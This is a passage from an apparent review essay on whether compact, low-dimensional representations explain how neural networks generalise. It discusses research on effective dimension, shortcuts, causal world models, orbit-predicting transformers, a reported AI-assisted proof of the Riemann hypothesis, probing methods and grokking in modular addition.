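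A further test by Li and colleagues counts against equating the useful part of a representation with the directions in which it varies most. They took a model with 7 billion parameters that answered 97 per cent of a set of multiple-choice science questions correctly. When they kept only the ten directions in which its activity varied most, accuracy dropped to 15.5 per cent, and keeping fifty raised it only to 30.8 per cent. When they deleted the top ten and kept the rest, accuracy was 96.6 per cent. The information this model needed for the questions therefore lay in the many directions in which its activity varied less. The model had not trained with any directions missing, however, and a network that had might do better.

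Li and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a model on example answers expanded its representations and improved its results on similar data, but made it less robust on different data. Defenders of compression would predict this pattern. However, fine-tuning changes much more than dimension, and a model might become less robust because its new training data are narrow.

### Compact codes early, richer codes later

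How many dimensions are best may depend on how much the learner has seen. Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2026), in *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure*, derived a formula for this. In their setting, a few hidden variables describe each input, such as the shape, size and position of an object. Each task is to sort inputs into two groups, for instance large and small. A simple classifier learns a task from *p* examples by comparing the average activity for each group. Its average error over all such tasks is

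$$E = \frac{1}{\pi}\tan^{-1}\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2p\,c^2\,\mathrm{PR}} + \frac{1}{f} + \frac{1}{s} - 1}$$

PR is the participation ratio of the activity, and *c* measures how strongly single units correlate with the hidden variables. *f* measures how far the variables occupy separate, equally strong directions, and equals 1 when they do so completely. *s* is higher when irrelevant variation stays out of those directions.

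Suppose that *c*² is 0.1 and that no irrelevant variation enters the directions that matter. The formula then gives these errors, where guessing would give 50 per cent:

| Examples | Effective dimension | Error if the variables are separate (*f* = 1) | Error if they overlap (*f* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 12% | 18% |
| 10 | 20 | 9% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.3% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.9% | 15% |

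If everything else stays the same, more dimensions help a network generalise, and they help most when examples are scarce. With many examples, the separation of the variables matters far more than the number of dimensions.

In practice other things do not stay equal, because spreading activity over more dimensions usually weakens its correlation with the variables. Wakhloo and colleagues therefore worked out the best code for a given number of examples, p. If a hidden variable has variance ω, the best code gives it a variance proportional to ω / (2pω + π × the sum of all the ω). For two variables with variances of 9 and 1, the best code for a single example gives the first about six times as much variance as the second, so its effective dimension is 1.3. With 100 examples it treats them almost equally, and its effective dimension is 2.0. A learner with little data does best to concentrate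 on the variables most likely to matter, and can attend to the others when it has more examples.

The researchers tested the formula on artificial networks and on recordings from monkeys and rats. In one network, which locates 12 points on a mouse's body in photographs, error fell from layer to layer while the dimension of the network's activity rose. The formula accounted for nearly all the differences in error.

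The rats' brain activity came from the same maze experiment that Rajpal and Goodman analysed. Over the first four sessions, the total dimension of the activity fell, but the dimension of the part that carried information about position and velocity rose. The most likely explanation is that the brain suppressed activity unrelated to navigation. Someone who measured only the total would conclude that the representation had become simpler, when its useful part had become richer. After the fourth session, the total dimension rose too.

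These results concern new tasks on familiar kinds of input. Supporting the claim about transfer would require results for test inputs whose statistics differ from those of the training inputs, which Wakhloo and colleagues leave to later work.

### Learning new categories

Two groups have tested image networks on categories absent from training, and both found that networks with higher-dimensional representations tended to perform better. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026), Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues first trained networks on the ten categories of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They then replaced each network's final classifier with a new one trained on other categories, keeping the rest of the network frozen. All the networks had fitted their training images almost perfectly and scored between 88 and 95 per cent on held-out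 ones, but their scores on the new categories varied widely.

The effective dimension of each category's cloud of points was among the best predictors of these differences. Networks that represented each category in fewer dimensions did worse on new categories. Chou and colleagues think such networks have become too specialised. A network that only needs to recognise dogs can discard the differences between dogs, but a later task might require those differences to tell breeds apart.

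They also compared pairs of publicly available networks that shared a design but differed in training. In one pair, the older version of RegNet_Y_1_6GF recognised 78 per cent of images in ImageNet, its training collection, and the newer one 81 per cent. The older version had the higher dimension, 11.1 against 8.6. When the researchers retrained only the final classifier to identify car models, the older version scored 54 per cent and the newer one 41 per cent.

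Among the pairs where dimension and a related measure gave a clear prediction, that prediction was right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73 per cent). Choosing the version with better ImageNet accuracy would have been right in only 37 per cent. The method did much worse on vision transformers (12 of 27) than on the other designs (80 of 99), so its accuracy may depend on the type of network.

In *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, Elmoznino and Bonner (2024) examined 568 layers from 46 networks. They gave each layer 50 example images from each of 50 new categories, then assigned further images to the category with the nearest average response. Layers with a higher effective dimension did considerably better. These layers also predicted activity in the visual cortex of monkeys and people more accurately, even when the researchers compared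 the same layer across differently trained networks.

One explanation for the result on categories is geometric. This classifier separates two categories using only the direction that joins their averages, so scatter in other directions doesn't affect it. If a category's images fill a ball of radius 1 evenly, their typical distance from the centre along any one direction is 1/√(*d* + 2), where *d* is the number of dimensions. That is 0.5 in two dimensions but only 0.1 in 98. With the same total scatter, categories in a high-dimensional space therefore overlap less along the direction the classifier uses.

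High dimension alone is not enough for a network to generalise. Chou and colleagues point out that untrained networks have category clouds of very high dimension and generalise poorly. Their measures of dimension also did not carry over to blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted versions of the training images, where ordinary test accuracy best predicted performance. Elmoznino and Bonner warn that a network's design affects its effective dimension in ways unrelated to learning, so comparisons between very different designs may be meaningless. Neither group changed a network's dimension while holding everything else constant, so richer training could have produced both the higher dimension and the better transfer.

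### Recombining separate factors

Defenders of compactness could reply that these image networks have the wrong kind of representation, and that the kind that transfers is a small set of separate factors. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a very simple case. A network receives two coordinates, *x* and *y*, and has to draw a blurred spot at that position. The training examples include every value of *x* and every value of *y*, but leave out all the spots in one region. To draw a spot there, the network has to combine an *x* and a *y* that it has never seen together.

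In one version, the network received the coordinates through just two units, one for each. This description of the image was about as compact as possible, and it kept the two factors perfectly separate, but the network still failed to generalise. Given coordinates in the missing region, it typically drew several spots, as if it were overlaying training images with the same *x* or the same *y*. Measurements showed that its later layers had mixed the two coordinates together again.

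Liang and colleagues found two remedies. One was to add training images of vertical and horizontal stripes, each showing a single coordinate. The network then learned to draw spots in the missing region. The number of training examples it needed grew in proportion to N, the image width in pixels, while the number needed by a network trained on spots alone grew in proportion to N³.

The other remedy gave each coordinate its own grid, the size of the image, and penalised complicated patterns in the grids. One part of the penalty seems to favour compactness, since it pushed each pattern towards a low rank, meaning a few simple components could make it up. Used alone, this part improved the drawings in the missing region only slightly. A second part, which discouraged the network from treating individual positions as special cases, helped much more, and the two together worked best.

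This is a toy problem, as the researchers acknowledge, and larger networks may behave differently. It still shows that a compact representation with separate factors doesn't guarantee transfer, because the layers that use the representation also have to keep the factors separate.

### Which version of the claim survives

This evidence does not fit the simplest explanation, that networks generalise because their representations have few dimensions. Liang and colleagues' network had a two-dimensional input and failed to generalise, while image networks with more dimensions learned new categories better. Good networks also do not always reduce dimension from layer to layer. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites many image and language networks that do, but Elmoznino and Bonner found that dimension tended to rise with depth in the networks they studied. *On the Relationship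 Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a high effective dimension in the final representation was the best single predictor of accuracy.

The evidence better supports the idea that dimensions should match the task. *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces* (2026) reports on networks that learned by trial and error to play Atari games and control simulated robots through bottlenecks of different widths. Performance was poor below a small width that differed from task to task, and stayed about the same above it. A network needs enough dimensions for its task, but in these experiments it gained nothing from having as few as possible.

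Matching also requires knowing the task in advance. Ten categories can be equally far apart in nine dimensions, so a network that maps every image of a category to one point needs only nine dimensions to classify CIFAR-10 perfectly. That network would be ideally matched to its training task, but nearly useless for telling dog breeds apart, because it maps every dog to the same point.

The claim that low dimension helps a network generalise holds up best when it is limited to discarding irrelevant variation. This version explains why the total dimension of the rats' activity could fall while the useful part grew, and why image networks do badly on new categories after discarding differences that the new task needs. But discarding isn't necessary, because reversible networks generalise well without it. In Wakhloo and colleagues' formula, irrelevant variation does no harm if it stays out of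 the directions that carry the relevant variables. A network can therefore either delete irrelevant variation or keep it separate, and only deletion has to make the representation more compact.

On this view, dimension falls when a network discards a lot of irrelevant detail and rises when it learns to represent more of what is relevant. Both can improve generalisation, which would explain why experiments have found effects in both directions. The claim therefore depends mostly on what counts as irrelevant. That depends on the data and tasks the network will later be given, so it cannot be determined in advance from the network or its number of dimensions.

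## What success outside the training data shows

A network that succeeds outside its training data may have learned the structure of its subject, or it may be relying on a correlation that happens to hold there too. Whether a test can distinguish these depends on how the test data differ from the training data. Researchers disagree about what counts as outside the training data.

### Two definitions of "outside"

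Interpolation is prediction between known examples, and extrapolation is prediction beyond them. With one variable, the difference is obvious. If a network has trained on temperatures from 10 to 20 degrees, a prediction at 15 is interpolation and a prediction at 30 is extrapolation. With many variables, the difference depends on how "between" is defined.

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) defines interpolation and extrapolation using the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the training points. On a flat surface, the hull is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points. A model interpolates when it predicts at a point inside the hull and extrapolates when it predicts anywhere else.

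On this definition, interpolation almost never happens in more than about 100 dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a *d*-dimensional ball. When *d* is large, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull unless there are more than about 2^(*d*/2)/*d* training points. For 100 dimensions that is about 11 trillion points, and even a small image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 dimensions.

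The same thing happens inside networks. Balestriero and colleagues took a network trained on the ImageNet photographs, which represents each image with 512 numbers, and picked some of those numbers at random. About 90 per cent of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images when they used 10 numbers, but only 1 per cent did when they used 30. Networks often do very well on images outside the hull, so the researchers conclude that being outside it is a poor predictor of whether a network will succeed.

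François Chollet and Matthew Watson's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* defines interpolation differently, as moving between training examples along a surface called a manifold. For example, handwritten digits occupy a tiny, connected part of the space of possible 28-by-28 grids of numbers, most of which look like static. One can morph a 3 into an 8 through a series of images that all look like handwriting. Averaging the two digits pixel by pixel is different, because the result usually isn't a digit. By this definition, most ordinary tests are interpolation.

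The same test point can count as inside the training data by one measure and outside it by another. Suppose a network is trained on 19 points on the upper half of a circle of radius 1, one every 10 degrees from 0 to 180. A new point at 5 degrees is halfway between two of them along the circle. But the hull has straight edges, and the midpoint of the edge between those two points is cos 5°, or about 0.9962, from the centre. The new point is at a distance of 1, so it lies about 0.0038 outside the hull. More training points would narrow the gap between the hull and the circle without closing it.

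| New point | Inside the convex hull? | Between training points along the circle? |
|---|---|---|
| On the circle at 5° | No | Yes |
| Halfway from the centre to the top | Yes | No, it is off the circle |
| On the circle at 270° | No | No |
| Directly above the circle's centre, out of its plane | No | No |

In *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, Ord (2024) names the case in the last row hyperpolation, which means predicting what happens when something varies that never varied in the data. Ord's example is a lamp that casts a patch of light on a wall. Suppose the edge of the patch follows the curve √(*x*² + 1), and we want to know where the edge would fall on a wall twice as far away. One guess is that the curve stays the same. Another is that the light forms a cone, √(*x*² + *y*²), where *y* is the distance to the wall and the original wall is at *y* = 1. At *x* = 0 and *y* = 2,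 the first guess gives 1 and the cone gives 2.

Ord prefers the cone because its formula is simpler than the curve's, as it omits the arbitrary constant 1. This is a good example for people who connect compression with transfer, since the simpler description also makes a prediction in a direction where there are no data. But infinitely many surfaces contain the same curve. Someone might have painted it on the wall, and the cone is right only if a lamp produced the curve.

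Neither the convex hull nor the manifold is a good guide to when a network will make mistakes. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, trained networks to classify digits and photographs, then used an autoencoder to compress the activity of their 128-unit last hidden layer. Eight dimensions, and sometimes four, preserved the networks' accuracy, and nearly all the test images lay inside the hull in those dimensions.

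This supports the view that networks interpolate, but reducing data to fewer dimensions can itself make points look closer together. Balestriero and colleagues showed this with the corners of an eight-dimensional cube, none of which lies inside the convex hull of the others. Standard methods for plotting such data in two dimensions placed many corners inside the hull of the others, which made them look like interpolation.

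Bonnasse-Gahot's more useful result is that, in 16 dimensions, an image's distance from the nearest training example predicted errors better than whether it was inside the hull, as about half the test images were. The network was more likely to misclassify an image that was inside the hull but far from every example, and it usually classified images just outside the hull correctly. Distance is therefore a better measure of how unfamiliar an image is, but it doesn't identify the regularity that the network used to classify the image.

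### Shortcuts as compression of the wrong kind

Image networks can have difficulty recognising a horse that isn't standing on grass, because horses in their training photographs are so often in pastures. *Information Structure in Mappings* (Conklin, 2025) gives this as an example of networks failing outside their training data. The rule "grass means horse" is a shortcut, but it is also compact and predicts well on photographs like those in the training data.

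Freeborn describes shortcuts as compressing noise rather than signal, but "noise" here covers both chance correlations and real ones. In an experiment in *Deep Learning with Python*, adding 784 random numbers to each image of a digit made a network about one percentage point less accurate on held-out images, because it had learned chance correlations between the random numbers and the digits. These correlations disappear in any new sample, so testing on held-out data reveals them. Testing on held-out photographs doesn't reveal that a network relies on the correlation between horses and grass, because that correlation is real and appears in those photographs too.

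A shortcut can even be the best compression of the training data. Suppose that half the photographs in a collection show horses, so that listing the correct answers takes one bit per photograph. A rule based on grass takes 50 bits to state and is right 95 per cent of the time, while a rule based on the animal's shape takes 350 bits and is right 99 per cent of the time. The totals below include the bits needed to list each rule's exceptions.

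| Photographs | Listing every answer | Grass rule and exceptions | Shape rule and exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 bits | 50 + 286 = 336 bits | 350 + 81 = 431 bits |
| 10,000 | 10,000 bits | 50 + 2,864 = 2,914 bits | 350 + 808 = 1,158 bits |

With 1,000 photographs, the grass rule compresses better, but with 10,000 its exceptions take up more space than the longer rule. If every horse stood on grass and nothing else did, though, the grass rule would have no exceptions and would compress better with any number of photographs.

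In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) describe a similar trade-off in a theory of Bayesian learning: a simpler but less accurate solution can be preferable until there are enough examples. They acknowledge that ordinary training need not find the solutions this theory favours. Their more general point is that two networks can do equally well in training, calculate their answers in different ways and then behave differently on new data.

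The grass rule would also pass many tests of transfer. It would work in another country's pastures, at dusk and with a different camera, but fail on a beach. The shape rule would work on the beach but might fail if only the horse's head were visible. The claim that a network "generalises out of distribution" therefore means very little unless it specifies the shift. Success on beaches rules out reliance on grass, but the network might still be relying on another cue, such as saddles.

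Even a small shift can expose a shortcut if it changes something that stayed constant in training. Freeborn recounts an experiment in which Gary Marcus trained a network to repeat the number it received, using only even numbers. It repeated nearby even numbers correctly but gave nonsensical answers for odd ones. If the numbers are in binary, this happens because every even number ends in 0, so "copy every digit" and "copy every digit except the last, then write 0" fit the training examples equally well. In Ord's terms, odd numbers require hyperpolation, because the last digit never varied in training.

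### The argument that robust agents must learn causes

If one shift can rule out one shortcut, enough shifts might rule out all of them. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved a version of this for agents that make decisions and receive rewards in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024). An agent's regret is the difference between its expected reward and the best it could have expected. If an agent's regret is low under every shift in a very large family, an observer can work out an approximate causal model from the agent's decisions alone. The model specifies how the variables that matter to the reward affect one another, and how strongly. The model is exact when regret is zero, and when regret is small, the possible error in the model's probabilities grows roughly in proportion to the regret.

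The core of the proof is a method for inferring an agent's beliefs from the point at which its decision changes. For example, a machine might decide each evening whether to cover a farmer's hay. If covering the hay costs 4 and rain on uncovered hay costs 10, the machine should cover it when the chance of rain is above 40 per cent.

1. The observer introduces a shift in which a sprinkler soaks the field with probability *q*, and otherwise the weather is left alone. The machine is told the value of *q*.
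2. The observer raises *q* until the machine starts covering the hay. Suppose this happens at 0.2. If the natural chance of rain is *p*, the total chance of wet hay is 0.2 + 0.8*p*. This must equal 0.4, so the machine is acting as if *p* were 0.25.
3. The observer sets the barometer to "low" by hand and repeats the test. If the machine still switches at 0.2, it doesn't treat the barometer as a cause of rain.
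4. The observer lowers the air pressure itself. If the machine now switches at a lower *q*, it treats pressure as affecting rain.

A machine that had learned only that low readings go with rain would cover the hay needlessly in step 3. That mistake would increase its regret, so a machine with low regret under all these shifts cannot have learned only this correlation.

The theorem makes several assumptions:

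- The shifts include setting or altering the value of any variable, and random mixtures of such changes.
- The agent knows which shift has happened.
- Different shifts call for different decisions, since otherwise one fixed habit would do.
- The decision doesn't affect the other variables that determine the reward, just as covering hay doesn't change the weather.

It also excludes rare coincidences, such as two effects that cancel out exactly.

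Ordinary tests of transfer don't come close to meeting these conditions. A benchmark usually has a handful of shifts, and each may change many things at once. Moving a horse to a beach changes the background, the light and perhaps the rider. Nobody tells the network what has changed, and researchers usually report its average accuracy, which can be high even if it does badly under one shift. The last assumption also excludes many uses of AI, such as chatbots, whose answers affect what the user says next.

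The theorem also shows less about the inside of an agent than its title suggests. "Learning a causal model" here means that the agent's decisions contain enough information to derive the model, whether or not the agent represents it compactly. A lookup table of the best decision for every shift would have zero regret, and an observer could derive the causal model from it in the same way. As with Block's machine, the main reason to doubt that a real system works like this is that the table would be far too big.

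### Predicting orbits without learning Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested a trained network on a new task rather than on changed inputs. The task should be easy for anyone who knows the underlying laws.

A transformer with 109 million parameters was trained on 10 million simulated sequences, each from a different solar system. It received the positions of the planets and their sun at regular intervals and learned to predict the next ones. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position. These systems came from the same simulator as the training examples, so they were held-out data but not out of distribution.

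Kepler could predict where planets would go, but Newton could also calculate the forces on them. Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. To test whether the network had learned anything like this law, Vafa and colleagues trained it further to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, using 1 per cent of the true values as examples. A network that already used forces should have done this easily, but this network's predictions were poor.

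The researchers then trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, which searches for formulas that fit data, to describe the law its predictions followed. This produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force depended on cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), where *m*₁ is a mass, and didn't depend on distance. When they repeated the procedure with a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, they recovered Newton's law every time.

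Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. They trained networks on records of games to choose legal moves, then on small new tasks whose answers depended only on the position of the pieces. A transformer trained on 20 million games was no better at treating identical positions alike than one with no previous training, and it was worse at telling different positions apart. Another type of network, when then trained to draw the board, often misplaced pieces but still produced a board with the same legal moves as the real one, so it had kept as much of the board as it needed to choose legal moves.

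Vafa and colleagues conclude that the orbit network had learned piecemeal rules instead of one compact model. The five formulas are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Symbolic regression returns a formula even when the predictions follow no simple law, so it might also have produced five odd formulas from a network that had learned one messy rule.

The force task may also have been unfair, because the network needed a planet's mass to calculate the force but could infer almost nothing about it from the positions. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, since a heavier planet feels a stronger pull but is also harder to move. The comparison model received the masses directly. This difference can't explain the whole failure, however, because three of the five formulas leave out distance, which the network could have worked out from the positions.

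At most, the experiment shows that a network can predict orbits almost perfectly on held-out data without having a usable idea of force. The network may still have understood something about orbits. Kepler didn't have Newton's law either, and most people would say he understood a good deal about how planets move.

### Changing the network's built-in assumptions

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the network failed because of how Vafa and colleagues designed it. Each coordinate was assigned to one of 7,000 bins, and training began with an unrelated random code for every bin, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues found that it learned this only roughly, with the codes for the points on a circular orbit forming four blurred clouds. Newton's law of gravitation depends on the square of distance, so a network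 that represents distance inaccurately is unlikely to discover it.

Liu and colleagues therefore gave their own transformers ordinary coordinates. At first, small errors accumulated until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the positions during training made the networks much more stable, and with the right amount of noise they predicted better than networks that used bins.

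They then varied how many past positions a network could use, and trained probes, which are small models that estimate a chosen quantity from a network's internal activity. A score of 1 means a probe estimates the quantity perfectly.

| Past positions available | Probe score for force | Probe score for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

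The network given a long history of positions seemed to fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler would have done, while the network given only two positions seemed to calculate forces, as Newton would have.

This is good evidence that Vafa and colleagues' result doesn't apply to all transformers, but giving the network only two positions strongly steered it towards computing the force. If a planet moved in a straight line, its next position would be twice the current one minus the previous one. Over a short time step, gravity adds a correction nearly proportional to the force. A network that predicts accurately from two positions must therefore produce something very close to the force, because that correction is the only thing missing from the straight-line guess.

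Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew that Newton's equation requires no more. Like Freeborn's system for Mars, which began with an ellipse, the network succeeded partly because of what people had built into it. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) distinguishes "system-centric" generalisation, which means handling situations the system hasn't met, from "developer-aware" generalisation, which means handling situations that neither the system nor its developers have met. The two-position network may generalise in the system-centric sense, but its developers already knew the law it was supposed to find.

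The network that seemed to use ellipses made better long-range predictions, because fitting a curve to many points reduces the effect of noise. Judging the two networks by their accuracy on familiar orbits would therefore favour the one without the deeper law. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that uses forces would do better in radically new situations.

One could test this by moving the planets to a heavier sun. Every sun in the simulated orbits had the same strength of gravity, so this would be hyperpolation. Neither network could have learned how the force depends on the sun's mass, so the two-position network might fail as badly as the other. Adding a second sun would also be a revealing test, because the planets would no longer follow ellipses. A network that had learned how one sun pulls would still need some way to add the two pulls. The probes also don't establish whether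 a network uses the quantities that researchers can read from it.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Some of the most impressive successes outside the training data are now in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

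The proof rules out some unflattering explanations of Claude's success. Claude can't have retrieved a stored answer, because nobody had proved the hypothesis before. The proof also can't depend on a correlation that happens to hold, the way a classifier's answer can depend on grass, because Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow. Claude may have used rules of thumb to find the steps, but human mathematicians do too.

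Blind trial and error isn't a plausible explanation either. Lean checks whether a step is valid, not whether it is useful. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that computer checks confirmed the proof and a much shorter, 76,000-line version of it. With only two valid choices per line, there would be 2^76,000 possible sequences, so something must have guided the search towards useful steps. Some of that guidance came from Alpöge, who directed the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as he put it in a remark quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

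The result is hard to reconcile with the view in *Deep Learning with Python* that nobody should expect a deep learning model to do "anything more than crude interpolation between its training samples". If the proof counts as interpolation because it combines known ideas, then so do most human proofs, and the word no longer marks a limit on what networks can do. On Chollet's earlier scale, "local" generalisation covers new examples of a known task, and "extreme" generalisation covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with old ones. A proof of a famous open problem goes well beyond local generalisation, but it is less clear that it reaches extreme generalisation, because Claude could have learned from a large body of existing work in the same field.

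The proof doesn't show what form Claude's internal representation takes. Claude might have relied on a few deep principles, or on thousands of separate techniques and a good sense of when to try each one. The length of the proof doesn't settle this. The second version is more than 200 times shorter than the first, but neither describes what is stored in the network. For the same reason, the proof isn't evidence that a low-dimensional representation helped Claude find it.

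Two months earlier, 25 Fields Medalists, including Terence Tao, had objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), they accepted that AI could now solve major problems but said that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. A proof of 17 million lines can make mathematicians certain that a theorem is true and still leave them with little idea why.

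Their complaint is about the purpose of mathematics. It doesn't imply that an AI system that solves a problem fails to understand it, but the distinction still applies to the system. On Hills's account, someone who understands why a theorem is true can explain it in their own words and draw similar conclusions from similar reasons. Rubinstein's checks confirmed that the proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a wider family of functions than the one Riemann studied. This is some evidence that Claude can draw similar conclusions from similar reasons. To test whether it can also explain the theorem, mathematicians could ask it which ideas the argument depends on and which parts would still hold if one of the assumptions were false, then check its answers against the proof.

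## Whether a network uses the structure found inside it

A network's output, even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, doesn't show how the network produced it, so researchers also look for structure in its internal activity. Finding structure doesn't show that the network uses it, because a network can contain information that has no effect on its output. A lower-dimensional representation can explain why a network generalises out of distribution only if the network uses that representation to produce its output.

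### Probes and interventions

After a network has been trained, researchers train a probe to predict a particular quantity, such as the force on a planet, from the activity of one layer. They run the network on many inputs, record the layer's activity and the true value of the quantity for each, and fit the probe to these pairs. If the probe then predicts the quantity correctly on new inputs, the layer carries information about it.

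A network may not use information that a probe can read from its activity. Suppose a layer has three units, and the next layer multiplies the activity of the third by zero. If the third unit tracked the temperature, a probe could read the temperature perfectly, but changing the unit's activity would not change the network's output.

The probe may also compute the information itself instead of reading it from the network. The moves of a board game determine where every piece is, so a powerful probe could work out the position from a layer that stored only the list of moves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this worry about a well-known network that predicts moves in Othello. To check for this, researchers run the same kind of probe on an untrained network for comparison. They also prefer linear probes, which can only add up the units' activities with fixed weights and so can't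 compute much themselves.

An intervention is a change made to the network's internal activity to see whether the output changes as predicted. Researchers can remove part of the activity (ablation), replace it with activity recorded from another input (patching), or edit it until a probe gives a different reading. In the example with three units, any of these would show that the third has no effect on the output.

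Beckmann and Queloz draw on recent philosophical work that sets two conditions for a feature to represent something. The feature must play a causal role in the relevant behaviour, and the system must use it in a way that explains the system's success. The second condition is needed because a causal role alone doesn't show what a feature represents. Removing almost any part of a car engine stops the car, but this doesn't show what the part is for. An intervention is therefore most informative when it produces a specific new output that researchers predicted.

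### A network that adds by rotating

The best-understood example is a small network that adds modulo 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. They used weight decay, a penalty that pushes the network's weights towards zero. The network soon got all its training sums right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the held-out sums rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this late jump grokking.

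Nanda and colleagues then worked out the network's method from its weights. It treats each number as an angle on a circle and adds two numbers by rotating through both angles. With 113 numbers evenly spaced round a circle, each step is 1/113 of a full turn. To add 110 and 5, one rotates by 110 steps and then by 5 more. The total of 115 steps is 2 more than a full turn, so the rotation ends at 2, which is the correct remainder when 115 is divided by 113.

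The network used five faster circles instead of this slow one. On them, adding 1 means moving 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 steps, and these numbers are the network's frequencies. It represents an angle by its cosine and sine, and combines two angles with a standard identity:

$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A \cos B - \sin A \sin B$$

At frequency 14, the number 110 is at 226.2 degrees and 5 is at 223.0. The identity gives (−0.692 × −0.731) − (−0.722 × −0.682), or about 0.014, which is the cosine of the combined angle, 89.2 degrees. A similar identity gives the sine. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the difference between the combined angle and that answer's angle, so a perfect match scores 1.

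| Frequency | Angle of 110 | Angle of 5 | Combined angle | Score for 2 | Score for 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 226.2° | 223.0° | 89.2° | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 25.5° | 197.5° | 223.0° | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 328.1° | 293.1° | 261.2° | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 318.6° | 309.0° | 267.6° | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 223.0° | 108.3° | 331.3° | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total | | | | 5 | 1.4 |

At frequency 14 alone, the wrong answer 10 does almost as well as 2. Over all five frequencies it falls far behind. (The table counts the frequencies equally, whereas the network gives some more weight than others.)

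The five circles take up ten directions, two for each, but a single number, the sum, fixes the position on all of them. Much like the ring wound through ten directions, the representation therefore has a high effective dimension but only one quantity to specify. The extra dimensions help the network here. A single circle would need only two directions, but the answers on either side of the right one would then score 0.998, and a little noise could make the network choose one of them.

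Nanda and colleagues also intervened on the network, because repeating patterns in its weights would not by themselves establish that it adds in this way. The layer that feeds the output has 512 units. When they kept only the ten relevant directions of its activity, the network's error halved. When they removed only those ten, the network did worse than if it had given every answer an equal chance. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the final scores significantly increased the error, but removing any other frequency did not.

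Other networks don't always find the same solution. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that small transformers use three to eight frequencies, and that changing the training settings can produce a different mechanism. However, *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports much the same periodic method in an image generator that adds numbers presented as pictures.

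Freeborn repeated the experiment with a two-layer network and 60 per cent of the sums, and saw the same late jump. He found that a few frequencies accounted for most of the variation in the scores the network gave to each answer. He takes this as strong evidence that the network has internalised a model of modular addition. But any network that gets the sums right would show part of this pattern, because scores that depend only on the total must have some of it. The interventions are better evidence about how a network gets its answers.

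### What happens when a network groks

Nanda and colleagues found that the method had been forming for thousands of passes before the jump in accuracy, although the jump looks like a sudden insight. They tracked how well the network did with only the five frequencies it ended up using, and how well it did on its training sums without them.

For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training sums and did not use the frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it gradually came to use the rotation method on the training sums, but accuracy on the held-out sums stayed low because what it had memorised still interfered. Weight decay then removed the memorised material, and accuracy on the held-out sums jumped. During the middle phase, a researcher could have found the beginnings of a correct general method inside a network that still failed on new sums.

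*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still gives this explanation. It adds an account by Varma and colleagues, in which a memorising circuit competes with a general one and weight decay favours the more efficient one. This account correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has found the rule goes back to memorising when researchers continue its training on far fewer examples.

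These results support a link between compression and generalisation. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked this task without weight decay or a similar penalty that favours compact solutions. But solving the test sums is not transfer, because each number from 0 to 112 appears in dozens of training sums and only the pairings are new.

A recurrent network trained on a simpler task did transfer. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained the network to read a string of zeros and ones and report whether the number of ones was odd. After training on every string of up to ten digits, it gave correct answers for strings of up to 10,000.

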